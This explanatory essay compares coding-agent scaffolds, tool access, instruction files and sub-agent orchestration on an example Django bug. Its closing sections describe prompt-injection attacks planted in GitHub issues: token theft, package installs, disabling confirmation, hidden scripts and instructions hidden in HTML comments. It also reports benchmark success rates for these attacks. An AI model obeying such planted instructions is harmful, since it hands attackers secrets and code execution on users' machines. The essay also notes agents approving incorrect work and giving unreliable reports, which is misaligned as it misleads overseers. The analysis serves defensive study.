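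SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent give the model similar authority, because SWE-agent adds its special commands to a Linux shell and the agent can still use ordinary Linux commands. The special commands limit how much of a file or search result enters the prompt at once, whereas in a bare shell that depends mostly on the command the model chooses. A limit of 100 lines saves tokens, but a planted instruction can still enter the prompt because it can fit on a single line.

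### Fixed pipelines and general platforms

Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with an ordinary program that decides which step comes next. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes it as a predefined pipeline of localization, repair and validation that achieves competitive performance. On the Django issue, such a pipeline would prompt the model to locate the fault, prompt it again to change that code, and then check the result.

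For repair, the pipeline is limited to what its designer planned. An agent in a loop can write a script to count database queries, notice something odd in the output and open another file. In a pipeline, the model can't decide to do any of this unless there is a step for it.

The same restriction also improves security. An instruction planted in the issue can still distort the diagnosis or put harmful code in the patch, but the model cannot follow an instruction to run an unrelated command because it has no tool for that. The protection is incomplete if validation runs tests, since running them also runs whatever code the model put in the patch.

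*SWE-MILE* also describes RepairAgent, which falls between a pipeline and an open loop. The model chooses its actions, but a finite-state machine tracks which stage the work has reached and limits the tools available at each stage. Such a design could, for example, withhold the edit tool until the agent has found the bug. Text the agent read during the search could then influence a later edit but couldn't trigger one immediately.

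OpenHands, by contrast, is a general platform for building agents, and *CUA-SWE* (2026) lists code, command-line and browser tools among its features. A browser helps when a bug shows only on the finished page, such as a login form that displays the wrong error. It also exposes the agent to everything on the pages it opens, including comments and advertisements. If the browser is signed in to an account, the agent may be able to act as that user by filling in forms and pressing buttons.

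Vals AI's leaderboard includes neither Agentless nor OpenHands, so it has no like-for-like scores to compare with the table above. The argument for using a pipeline instead of a loop is therefore based more on cost and control than on a measured advantage in repair.

### Codex's built-in tools

Like mini-SWE-agent, Codex has a shell, but it also has several other ways to get information and act on it. Its details change often, so the dates below matter.

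In Bolin's January 2026 example, the agent's tools were a shell, a planning tool, web search and an external weather service. A call to the shell specifies a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The planning tool only updates a list of steps, which helps the model keep track of a long repair but gives it no new authority. Codex Knowledge Base, a third-party site, also lists `apply_patch`, a tool for editing files. If the shell can already write to the same files, `apply_patch` adds little to the agent's authority.

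The shell is the most useful tool for repair, since it can search the code and run the tests. It can also bring private text from the developer's machine into the prompt. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of how the user had configured it. OpenAI's *示例配置* ("Sample Configuration"), a Chinese-language page from September 2026, includes rules that deny access to chosen files, such as those that hold passwords. The sandbox and the rules for when Codex must ask for approval determine what the shell can change or send.

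Codex has web search on by default for local tasks. OpenAI's *Config basics* explained in May 2026 that the results normally come from a cache, an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. An attacker who changes a page therefore can't be sure that the agent will receive the new version. But someone may have planted hostile text before OpenAI indexed the page, and OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Giving Codex full access to the machine also switches search to live pages by default, which exposes the agent to more recent hostile text when it has the most authority to act on it.

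The September configuration lists four search modes: disabled, cached, indexed and live. Its controls for web search and external tool servers are separate from the sandbox's network rules, so someone running a benchmark could block all network access from the shell and still leave search on. A fair test of repair needs search disabled too, because even a cached copy of a merged pull request reveals the fix.

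### Instruction files and skills

Codex reads its instruction files before it does any work in a run. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as of May 2026, describes the order. If a developer starts Codex in Django's `django/contrib/auth` folder, Codex first looks for a personal file in the user's Codex folder. It then goes to the project root, which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* defines by default as the folder containing `.git`, and works down through `django` and `django/contrib` to `django/contrib/auth`. It takes at most one file from each folder and joins them in that order.

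Codex decides which instruction files take precedence in two ways. Within a folder, a file called `AGENTS.override.md` replaces `AGENTS.md`, so the model never receives the replaced text. Between folders, the model receives all the files, and those closest to the working folder take precedence because they come last. If the root file requires the full test suite and the authentication folder's file requires only the authentication tests, nothing outside the model enforces the second rule over the first.

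The files share a limit of 32 KiB by default, and OpenAI says Codex stops adding files once it reaches the limit. Since Codex starts at the root, a very long root file could use up the limit before Codex reaches the file closest to the code, which should take precedence. Codex also stops at the working folder, so if the developer had started it at the root, the initial prompt would not have included the authentication folder's instructions.

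For repair, these files help mainly by saving the agent from having to rediscover how the project works. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, in a copy from June 2026, recommends including the build and test commands, the coding conventions and a definition of finished work. But anyone who can change these files can give the model instructions directly in every run, and attackers have exploited this.

The manual also suggests asking Codex for a retrospective and updating AGENTS.md after it makes the same mistake twice. This can save a lot of repeated work. But if the agent drafts the update after reading a misleading issue, its mistake can become guidance for later runs, so a person should read the change before saving it.

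A repository can also contain its own settings file, `.codex/config.toml`. Settings can have more direct effects than guidance because the scaffold applies them without relying on the model to follow them. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* (March 2026 copy), Codex may start in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted, so users have reason to check the settings as well as the code before trusting a folder.

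Skills load later than instruction files. The prompt lists the available skills, and the agent loads a skill's full text, from a file called SKILL.md, only when it is relevant. For example, an agent fixing a login bug might never open a project's skill for writing database migrations. This saves space in the prompt but makes the agent's instructions harder to review in advance, because the relevant text may not enter the prompt until the middle of the task. Following a skill can involve any tool the agent already has.

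### External tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to programs, called servers, outside its scaffold. In Codex, the user lists a server in the configuration file, and Codex either starts it on the same machine or connects to it at a web address. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and Codex adds them to the tool list in the prompt. When the model calls one of these tools, Codex passes the call to the server and appends the result to the prompt.

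The sample configuration's entry for a GitHub server allows a tool that lists issues, blocks one that deletes them, and gives the server the user's GitHub token. An agent working on the Django bug could use this server to find related reports and learn, for example, that some sites log people in by email address, which could help it put the two new lines in the right place. Its prompt would then contain issues written by strangers, and its calls would have whatever permissions the token grants.

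Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent that can't reach the network through its shell may still be able to post a comment through a GitHub MCP server. OpenAI says that Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call that the tool's own description marks as destructive. A careless or dishonest server developer can leave that mark out, so the list of permitted tools is the more reliable control.

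The list of tools may also change during a session, because a server can announce new ones at any time. Bolin notes that a changed tool list makes the model process the whole prompt again. It also complicates review, because the model may later have tools that the user did not check at the start.

Long tool lists take up space in every prompt. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Kundel explained that Codex can leave some tools out of the initial prompt and make them available later. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a similar approach in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that finds MCP tools only when it needs them. Both methods leave more room for code, but they don't restrict what the agent can do, because it can still reach the tools it hasn't loaded.

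### When the context fills

A long repair can produce more text than the model's context window holds. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. The sample configuration gives an example compaction threshold of 64,000 tokens for a 128,000-token window. If the user doesn't set these values, Codex uses the model's defaults.

In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation history. By January 2026, Codex shortened the history automatically. OpenAI's server now returns a shorter list of items. One item preserves information from the conversation for the model, but it is encrypted, so the user can't read it.

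Compaction adds no tools, but it lets the agent keep working when its context window would otherwise fill up. The compacted text can leave out something important, such as the user's request to leave a certain function alone. It can also reword an instruction planted in a stranger's comment, for instance as a remaining step in the plan. If the new wording doesn't mention the source, the instruction can look like the agent's own conclusion.

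SWE-agent shrinks old outputs more crudely, removing them by age regardless of what they contain. A planted sentence therefore disappears from the prompt after a few rounds, but anything the model wrote in response to it stays. In the 2024 tests, this method raised the score from 15.0% to 18.0%, so discarding old text also helped with repair.

Even instructions that remain in the prompt can lose their influence as a session grows, a problem Bui calls instruction fade-out. To counter this, OpenDev inserts short reminders when certain events occur. Its developers can have it repeat a safety rule just before the agent takes a risky action, when the original rule may be thousands of lines back.

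Codex's optional memory feature can also carry text from one session into later ones. A setting, off in the sample configuration, disables memory when outside material has entered the conversation. The setting's former name included MCP and web search but not issue text or repository files, which strangers may also have written.

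## Dividing the work among sub-agents

Compaction shortens a conversation that has already grown long. A scaffold can also keep a conversation from growing long by handing part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own prompt that does one job and reports back. The sub-agent might open forty files to find a bug, but the agent that started it receives only a short account of what it found. The agent or program that hands out the jobs and combines the reports is called the orchestrator.

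Sub-agents are now common in coding tools. Willison (2026) lists seven that offer them, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. It is less clear whether sub-agents produce better patches than one agent working alone. That depends partly on how the developer divides the work.

### Fixed roles

Early multi-agent systems for issue resolution copied the organisation of a software team. MAGIS, from 2024, has a manager, a repository custodian, developers and a quality assurance engineer. The custodian finds the relevant files, the manager turns the issue into tasks for the developers, and the quality assurance engineer comments on each change. In CodeR, from the same year, a manager picks one of several prewritten plans. A reproducer, a fault localizer, an editor and a verifier then carry out the plan, and each one's report of success or failure determines the next step. In HyperAgent, a planner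 sends requests to a navigator, an editor and an executor that runs code, and they send summaries back to the planner.

Fixed roles make a system easier to test, because its designer knows in advance what each part does and which tools it needs. But some jobs fit none of the roles. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AORCHESTRA* that a predefined set of sub-agents can't cover the variety of subtasks in open-ended work. On the Django login issue, for example, someone might want to test whether skipping the password hasher reveals which usernames exist. A team with a localizer, an editor and a verifier has no obvious member for that.

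### Sub-agents created as needed

The AOrchestra system of Ruan and colleagues creates sub-agents as needed instead of using standing roles. Its orchestrator describes each sub-agent with four fields: an instruction, the context it needs, the tools it may use and the model that runs it. The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer, so it can't open a file or run a command itself.

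A sub-agent starts with only the instruction and context the orchestrator gives it. It returns a summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator then uses what it has learned to write the next delegation. In the experiments, the orchestrator could delegate up to ten times, and each sub-agent could take up to 50 steps.

Choosing what context to give a sub-agent is the hard part. Ruan and colleagues compared three options on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions rather than code repair. Sub-agents answered 86% correctly when given only an instruction, 84% when given the orchestrator's whole history, and 96% when given a selection from that history. The selection's advantage amounts to five or six questions, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a sub-agent can do worse with too little context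 or too much.

### Parallel attempts with a selector

In a third arrangement, several agents each attempt the whole task in parallel. Each starts with the same issue and a fresh copy of the repository, works without access to the others' work, and returns a patch. A selector, often another model, then chooses one patch to submit.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes several systems of this kind. ByteDance's TRAE used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini to write patches and o1 to choose among them. It resolved about 70% of SWE-bench Verified in May 2025. AgentScope ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times and used a version of the open model Qwen2.5, trained for the purpose, to choose a patch. It resolved 63.4%, and no other submission using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better.

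The selector has no access to the hidden tests, so it has to choose by reading the patches or running its own tests. Choosing at random among one agent's attempts would give the same expected score as a single attempt, while always choosing a correct patch when there is one would give the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved. In one of Ruan and colleagues' comparisons, a simple agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 48% of the tasks in one try and 87% at least once in three, so a perfect selector would have added 39 points. Three attempts also cost about three times as much as one, not counting the cost of the selector.

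### The Django fix split three ways

Suppose an orchestrator divided the login issue, django__django-11451, among an explorer, a fixer and a reviewer. The work might look like this:

| Sub-agent | What it sees | What it may do | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | The issue and any file it opens | Search and read | The location of `authenticate`, how the function fills in an empty username, why the hasher runs, and which tests cover it |
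| Fixer | The issue, the explorer's report and any file it opens | Edit files and run tests | A two-line patch and the test results |
| Reviewer | The issue, the patch and the code around it | Read files and run tests | Approval, or a description of a login that would now fail |

The explorer's report has to mention the sites where people log in with an email address. If it says only that the function should return early when the username is missing, the fixer may put the check too early, as GPT-5.2 did when it wrote the patch from memory. A single agent that had read the function would still have the code for those sites in its prompt. The fixer could reopen the file, but that would repeat the explorer's work.

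The reviewer is useful because it doesn't see the fixer's reasoning. If the fixer wrongly concludes that its check is in the right place, a reviewer that reads the same argument may accept it. A reviewer that starts from the patch is more likely to try an email login and find the mistake. The agents' reports can also carry injected instructions from one agent to the next, but dividing authority among the agents can limit the damage.

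Splitting this issue probably wouldn't save tokens. In the earlier example, the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per round, so a single agent that finishes in 12 rounds sends 186,000 tokens in total. Three sub-agents and an orchestrator, each running four rounds, send 184,000. If each sub-agent needs two extra rounds to reread the code, the total rises to 271,000, which is 46% more than the single agent sends.

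Dividing a long job among sub-agents reduces the number of tokens sent. One agent working for 100 rounds sends about 6 million tokens, while three sub-agents with 33 rounds each and the same orchestrator send about 2.6 million. The sub-agents could take 50 rounds each, or 150 in total, and still send fewer tokens than the single agent. The saving in money would be smaller if the provider charges less for repeated text.

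### Sub-agents in Codex

OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026, describes three built-in types: `default` for general work, `worker` for implementing and fixing things, and `explorer` for reading a codebase. Developers can add their own types as files in a personal folder or in the project's `.codex/agents/` folder. A reviewer for the Django login code might look like this:

```toml
name = "auth_reviewer"
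description = "Checks changes to the login code."
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
developer_instructions = """
Read the patch and the whole function it changes.
Describe any login that worked before and would now fail.
"""
```

The file must include a name, a description and instructions. It can also set a model, a reasoning effort, MCP servers and skills, and the sub-agent inherits whatever the file leaves out. If a custom agent has the same name as a built-in one, Codex uses the custom agent, so a file in a project could replace the built-in explorer.

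Sub-agents also inherit the sandbox and approval settings of the session that starts them. A custom file can set a stricter sandbox, as the example does, but OpenAI says that choices the user makes during the session override the file's defaults. If the user has switched the session to full access, a reviewer marked read-only may therefore be able to write. When a sub-agent needs approval, the request appears in the user's terminal with the name of the thread it came from. If nobody can answer, for example in an automated run, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

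In May, Codex allowed six open agent threads and one level of nesting by default, so the main agent could start sub-agents but the sub-agents could not start their own. OpenAI warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, using more tokens and making the run less predictable. An experimental tool could start one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, with a default limit of 30 minutes per worker. This suits repeated jobs, such as checking every package in a repository for the same mistake.

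When several sub-agents are running, Codex waits for all the requested results and then gives the user one combined response. The user can open each sub-agent's thread to see its work. A user who read only the combined response would not see the files the explorer opened or the uncertainties it left out of its report.

### Who decides to start a sub-agent

In May, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked, and OpenAI kept that rule in its June documentation. By September, a Chinese-language version of the page said that Codex on a developer's machine also starts them when an applicable AGENTS.md file or skill calls for it. A project's contributors can therefore make Codex start sub-agents even if the user never asked for any.

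OpenAI's hosted products go further by letting the model delegate without a request. ChatGPT Work allows this when the user selects Ultra, the highest setting, though most other settings still require a request. In the Responses API, which developers use to build their own applications, the model can decide when to delegate once the developer switches the feature on. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* suggests an instruction that developers can add if they want sub-agents only on request. In July 2026 the feature worked with the GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI later extended it to GPT-6.2 Astra and others. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* shows the same switch for agents that run on a hosted version of Codex's scaffold.

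| | Codex, May 2026 | Codex, September 2026 | Responses API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a sub-agent | The user's explicit request | The user's request, AGENTS.md or a skill | The model's decision, once the developer enables the feature |
| Default number at once | 6 threads | Codex chooses; OpenAI gives no number | 3, not counting the main agent |
| Default nesting | 1 level | No setting listed | No fixed limit |
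| Tools | Inherited, but custom files can change them | Inherited, but custom files can change them | The same for every agent |

The limit of three in the Responses API applies to sub-agents active at the same time, including those that other sub-agents have started. It doesn't limit how many the model creates over a run. A developer who wants to cap the cost therefore needs another control, but OpenAI notes that the API's usual limit on tool calls doesn't work with this feature.

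The main agent decides how much of its conversation to pass on when it starts a sub-agent. It can then send further messages, assign new tasks, wait for results or interrupt the work. The developer's application receives a record of who sent a message to whom, but the messages are encrypted, so if a sub-agent returns a bad patch, the developer may be unable to check whether the instructions it received caused the problem.

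### Whether division produces better repairs

Leaderboards include many systems but don't compare them under controlled conditions. Martinez and Franch examined 178 leaderboard submissions from 80 systems, covering SWE-bench Lite and Verified up to July 2025. They sorted the systems by whether a person had designed the workflow, how freely the system could choose its next step, and whether it used no agent, one or several. They found that no architecture consistently produced the best results.

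The top three scores on Verified were within ten instances of each other. A TRAE entry that combined four models resolved 75.2%, Refact.ai resolved 74.4% with two, and Anthropic's entry resolved 73.2% with Claude 4 Opus alone. The entries differ in models and budgets as well as design, so even a larger gap would not show that the design was responsible.

Ruan and colleagues provide a better comparison because they ran each system with the same models. Their main competitors were OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. These are the shares of 100 randomly chosen Verified instances that each system resolved in one attempt:

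| System | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64% | 48% | 63% |
| OpenHands | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 56% | 84% | 44% |
| AOrchestra | 82% | 76% | 70% |

AOrchestra used Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator in every comparison and varied only the model its sub-agents used. With Gemini throughout, it beat the best single agent by 18 points, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 100 instances. It led by two points with Haiku and trailed mini-SWE-agent by eight with DeepSeek, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

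Much of AOrchestra's advantage disappears when every system gets three tries. With Gemini, AOrchestra solved 86% of the instances at least once and mini-SWE-agent solved 85%. With each of the other two models, at least one single-agent system did better than AOrchestra. So the orchestrator seems to make success on the first try more likely without greatly increasing the number of issues the system can solve at all.

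With Haiku, mini-SWE-agent solved 44% of issues in one try and 83% at least once in three tries. If every issue had the same 44% chance on each try, three tries would solve 82%. Real issues vary in difficulty, so retrying normally helps less than that. Many of the failures may therefore have come from something like a crash or a badly formed command rather than from the difficulty of the bug. An orchestrator can recover from such a failure by starting another sub-agent, but a few lines of code that rerun the single agent can do the same.

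Ruan and colleagues don't report what AOrchestra cost on SWE-bench. On GAIA, with Gemini 3 Flash, it answered 80.0% of the questions correctly at $0.79 per question, about eleven times the price of ReAct, which answered 49.1% at $0.07. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agent model, AOrchestra scored 67.9% at $0.14 per question, which was better and cheaper than ReAct with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (53.9% at $0.19).

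The system also needs a capable orchestrator. When Ruan and colleagues kept Gemini for the sub-agents but replaced the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the GAIA score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training the small model on examples of good delegation raised the score to 68.5% but nearly doubled the cost per question.

### How multi-agent systems fail

In the 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues read records of failed runs from several multi-agent systems, including HyperAgent, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group covers failures in system design, such as agents that don't follow their role or don't stop when they should. The second covers failures in coordination, such as an agent that doesn't pass on information or ignores another agent's input. The third covers failures in checking the result, such as stopping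 too early or approving incorrect work.

The Django example could fail in all three ways. The explorer might start editing the file or leave the email logins out of its report, and the reviewer might approve the patch after running only the test for a missing username. A reviewer helps with the first two problems only if it does its job well.

Cemri and colleagues' findings don't show that one agent would have done better on the same tasks. A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or skip the tests. But coordination failures can only happen with at least two agents, so dividing the work always adds some risk that a single agent doesn't have. The systems they studied ran mostly on models from 2024, and newer models may follow their roles more reliably.

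Tests by Zeng and colleagues showed that unreliable reports remain a problem with newer models. An orchestrator that can't open the files itself, like AOrchestra's, would have to send another sub-agent to check which reports were true.

### Separate contexts and separate files

The strongest argument for sub-agents is that they keep irrelevant text out of the main conversation. OpenAI warns that logs, search results and command output can bury the requirements and make a session less reliable over time. SWE-agent's results support this warning, since it fixed more bugs when its scaffold removed old tool output from the prompt. They also show that a scaffold can provide some of this benefit without a second agent.

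Agents with separate conversations can still overwrite each other's files. *CAID* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises tests of a system in which a manager assigns work to several engineer agents. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a single agent scored 57.2%. Several agents scored 55.5% when they shared a workspace and 63.3% when each had its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write software libraries, separate worktrees raised the score from 56.1% to 59.1%. The jobs in both benchmarks are much larger than the typical SWE-bench issue, so there is more work for agents to do in parallel.

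Vaughan also writes that Codex automatically creates a worktree for each sub-agent. OpenAI's pages on sub-agents don't mention this, and OpenAI warns that agents editing code at the same time can cause conflicts. A developer should check that each sub-agent has its own worktree before letting two of them edit one project.

OpenAI recommends trying parallel agents first on work that consists mostly of reading, such as exploring code or analysing test failures. It advises using one agent when the task is small or each step depends on the one before. The Django login fix is small, and its steps depend on each other, since the fixer can't start until someone has found the function and the reviewer can't start until there is a patch. A search for every place where Django's own code calls `authenticate` would suit several agents better, because each could read a different part of the repository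 and return a short list.

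## Instructions placed in the issue text

Single-agent and multi-agent systems both start from the issue. On a public project, anyone with an account can write an issue, and the user then tells the agent to solve it. Other outside text usually lacks one of these two properties. A maintainer has to approve source code before it enters the project, and when an agent looks something up on a stranger's web page, nobody has asked it to do what the page's author wants.

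Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, compare issues with README files, the introductory pages of software projects. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, whereas strangers write issues and the maintainers' own agents read them, sometimes automatically as soon as an issue arrives. Those agents often have access tokens that let them change the repository.

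Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that addresses an AI agent but isn't displayed on GitHub's pages. They found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issues. That is about one in 3.3 million items, so most maintainers will never come across one. But the attackers chose their targets with some care. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including the Codex repository. Nine of the attacks named tools or output fields of the project's own agent, which the attacker could only have learned by reading the project's workflow files. The count is a minimum because it leaves out instructions visible on the page.

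### Orders that have nothing to do with the bug

In most of the attacks in the census, the attacker asks for something unrelated to the reported problem. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets from the agent's environment, and 16 were attempts to use the agent for some other job.

One of the 19 appeared in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The visible part was an ordinary report about a crash. The hidden part instructed the project's agent for finding duplicate reports to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step could expose it. The others were often pettier. One account filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories, instructing any agent that picked up the work to first star all of the account's projects and follow the account.

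A model has a fair chance of noticing such instructions, because looking for duplicates doesn't involve copying a token. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models standing in for the targeted agents. They report successes against one, a small, fast model that carried out 19% of the attacks, or about eight. This is still a concern for projects that sort new issues automatically, since a small, fast model is a natural choice for that work.

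### Unsafe steps presented as part of the fix

The attacker could instead make the harmful step look like part of the repair, for example by claiming that the login bug only shows up with a certain test package installed. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested this kind of attack on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and 66.5% of their malicious issues got past every guardrail in the agents and the models.

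Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* started with six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy, which does algebra, and requests, which fetches web pages. It turned these into 696 malicious variants and tested each one on six pairings of agent and model, for 4,176 runs. An attack succeeded if the agent executed the unsafe action, which happened in 2,776 runs.

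The Codex Knowledge Base has published several posts that break these results down. The post of 6 August, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), gives the rates for the four unsafe actions:

| Unsafe action | Runs in which the agent executed it |
|---|---|
| Installing a package that the attacker controls | 96.6% |
| Changing an agent's configuration file so that it stops asking for confirmation | 84.7% |
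| Creating a hidden script that can run again later | 59.8% |
| Starting so many threads that the machine slows down or fails | 24.9% |

The order of the table seems to follow how ordinary each step looks. Programmers install packages every day, but very few bug fixes need 10,000 threads. The order doesn't follow the amount of damage, since a hostile package can run any code with the developer's permissions, which is potentially much worse than an overloaded machine.

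The attackers' instructions were placed in six formats. Five of them (the issue's main text, a comment on the issue, a comment in the source code, a PDF and an external website) each had a success rate of 72.2%. The sixth, the alt text that describes an image, had a success rate of 16.7%. One post suggests that the system lost the alt text when it processed the image, while others say that the models treated the text as untrusted. Distrust can explain at most two thirds of the alt-text failures. The totals imply that about 360 of roughly 430 alt-text runs failed, and the models rejected an instruction because of its source in only 240 runs across the whole benchmark.

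In *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), Singh and colleagues tried smaller variations. They moved the instruction to the top, middle or bottom of the text, translated it, put it in capitals, shrank it to one-point type or hid it from human readers. None of these changes made much difference, so attackers have little reason to refine the presentation, and looking for odd formatting does little to help defenders.

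It also means the 4,176 runs contain less information than 4,176 independent runs would. If ten versions of an instruction nearly always have the same outcome, running all ten provides little more information than running one.

The results for the pairings look similar. A second post titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), from 27 August, lists five of the six, and the sixth, GPT-5.4 in Cursor, follows from Cursor's overall rate of 66.5%:

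| Model | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 41.1% | 41.1% |

A September post, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), reports that Claude Code ran GPT-5.4 as well. If the rates are correct, this can't be, because Claude Code's overall rate would then be about 57%, not the 41.1% given in the same post.

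Codex Desktop had the worst average of the three agents, at 79.2%, but the table suggests that its models were the cause, since each model did equally badly in every agent that ran it. Sonnet 4.6 did best. The post of 27 August reports that it refused every hidden script and every flood of threads, but installed the attacker's package in 83.3% of runs and changed the configuration in 69.4%. Those two figures are slightly too low to produce its overall rate of 41.1%, though the pattern agrees with the paper's abstract, where Singh and colleagues describe Sonnet as more selective about high-impact actions.

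In the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model openly refused 1,160 times and distrusted the source 240 times, so the scaffolds blocked none of the attacks. Singh and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that rejection came "almost entirely" from the models. They also put boundary markers around outside text to show the model that the text was data, not instructions, but this gave little protection.

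I would not conclude from this that asking a person for approval is useless. According to the post of 6 August, the agents ran in autonomous mode, which let them work without asking.

Promptfoo notes that the 66.5% applies to variants of six issues from two projects, with a single wording of the developer's request. It is neither an estimate for real issue trackers nor a ranking of vendors. All three models also have successors now, which may explain some of the gap between this result and the 19% in Nakibly and Babo's replay. Differences between the attacks probably explain some of it too. Singh and colleagues made their injected text look like part of the work, while several of the real attackers disguised theirs as a system message with new orders, which is easier for a model to recognize as suspicious.

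### Text that the model sees and the maintainer doesn't

An attacker can hide either kind of instruction. People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a plain-text format with codes for formatting such as headings and links. A maintainer reads the formatted page in a browser, but most agents receive the raw text, including parts that the page never displays. Attackers most often hide instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in the raw text that browsers don't display.

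Hidden text is not suspicious in itself. Nakibly and Babo found it in 3.4% of the items they searched, even after removing the markers that automated tools leave behind. Most of it was harmless, such as the guidance for reporters that projects put in their issue templates.

Hiding an instruction helps an attacker when a person reads the issue before giving it to an agent, though Singh and colleagues' variations showed that it doesn't make a model more likely to follow the instruction. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated such an attack against GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which opens a pull request when a maintainer assigns it an issue. Trail of Bits built a small website as the target and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. A maintainer would have seen only this request on the page, but the text that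 reached Copilot also contained hidden instructions.

Copilot added the two languages and, in the same pull request, switched one of the project's dependencies to a tampered copy. The change was in a lock file, which records exactly where each package comes from. Programmers rarely check these files line by line. After a maintainer merged the pull request and put the new version online, an outsider could run commands on the website's server. Copilot's firewall limited which addresses Copilot could reach, but it allowed GitHub's own file hosting, where anyone can store a file.

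Trail of Bits showed that the attack can work but did not measure how often it does. Its post describes Copilot as it was in August 2025. GitHub was already removing HTML comments from issues before passing them to Copilot, so Trail of Bits hid the instructions in another kind of markup.

The most encouraging result in the census is that none of the five models carried out any of the 43 attacks once Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments. But they had searched issues only for HTML comments, so the test doesn't cover instructions hidden there in other ways. A stronger defence would give the agent only the text that a person sees on the page. However, this would also remove the hidden markers that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo counted 1,519 such markers, about 35 for every attack.

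Removing hidden text loses very little of a bug report's useful content, because an honest reporter has no reason to hide anything from the maintainers. It leaves visible instructions in place, and those worked just as well as hidden ones in IssueTrojanBench.

### A bug report is also a request

The simplest defence against visible instructions, telling the agent to ignore any it finds in the issue, would also block legitimate ones. On the Django login issue, the agent would have to ignore the two lines that Augustin proposed, which were the right fix. Taken literally, the rule would also cover his title, since "shouldn't make a database query" is an instruction to change the code, and it would cover most of the text in a feature request.

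An attacker can exploit this without pretending to be someone else. Nakibly and Babo describe a game for the chat service Discord in which a bot files players' feature requests as issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One player requested a new command that would also award that player a huge number of points, and wanted that part kept secret during review. For the attack to succeed, the agent would only have to treat the request as a specification, as the owner had set it up to do.

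The wording of an issue is a poor guide to whether it contains an attack. Nakibly and Babo first tried searching a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. Twenty-nine of the false alarms were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack. An agent that refused every issue containing such phrases couldn't help fix the vulnerabilities that people report in other agents.

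Language models were better at this but still made many mistakes. After Nakibly and Babo removed issue-template text, 1,019 items remained that their stronger model had labelled as attacks. Human reviewers agreed with 32 of these labels. They also found 11 attacks that the model had classed as mere attempts to influence what an agent writes. Attacks are so rare that even a careful filter will raise mostly false alarms, and this one started with 4.9 million pieces of hidden text. But the reviewers could also look at the rest of the issue, the project's code and the author's history, which the model lacked. This context matters because a sentence that is a routine setting when a maintainer writes it for the project's own agent can be an attack when it comes from a stranger.

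Knowing who opened an issue can therefore help in judging whether to trust it, and GitHub records whether that person belongs to the project. But this isn't enough on its own, because an outsider's report may well be correct and an attacker may take over a trusted account.

A more useful question is what would happen if the agent followed the suggestion. Augustin's two lines have no effect until the agent has edited the file and someone runs the code. Before that, the agent can compare them with the rest of the function, and afterwards it can run the tests and undo the edit. But installing a package may itself run the package's code, so the damage may be done before the agent finds out that the package doesn't help with the bug.

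Under a division like the one Promptfoo recommends, the user's request to fix the issue would authorise the agent to investigate and change code. Anything in the issue that called for a new dependency, a change to security settings, a script that runs repeatedly or a command that uses a lot of computing resources would need separate approval. A person would then decide whether to allow each of the four actions in IssueTrojanBench. The agent could still use a reporter's diagnosis, example or proposed patch, although a patch can fix the bug and also introduce a vulnerability.

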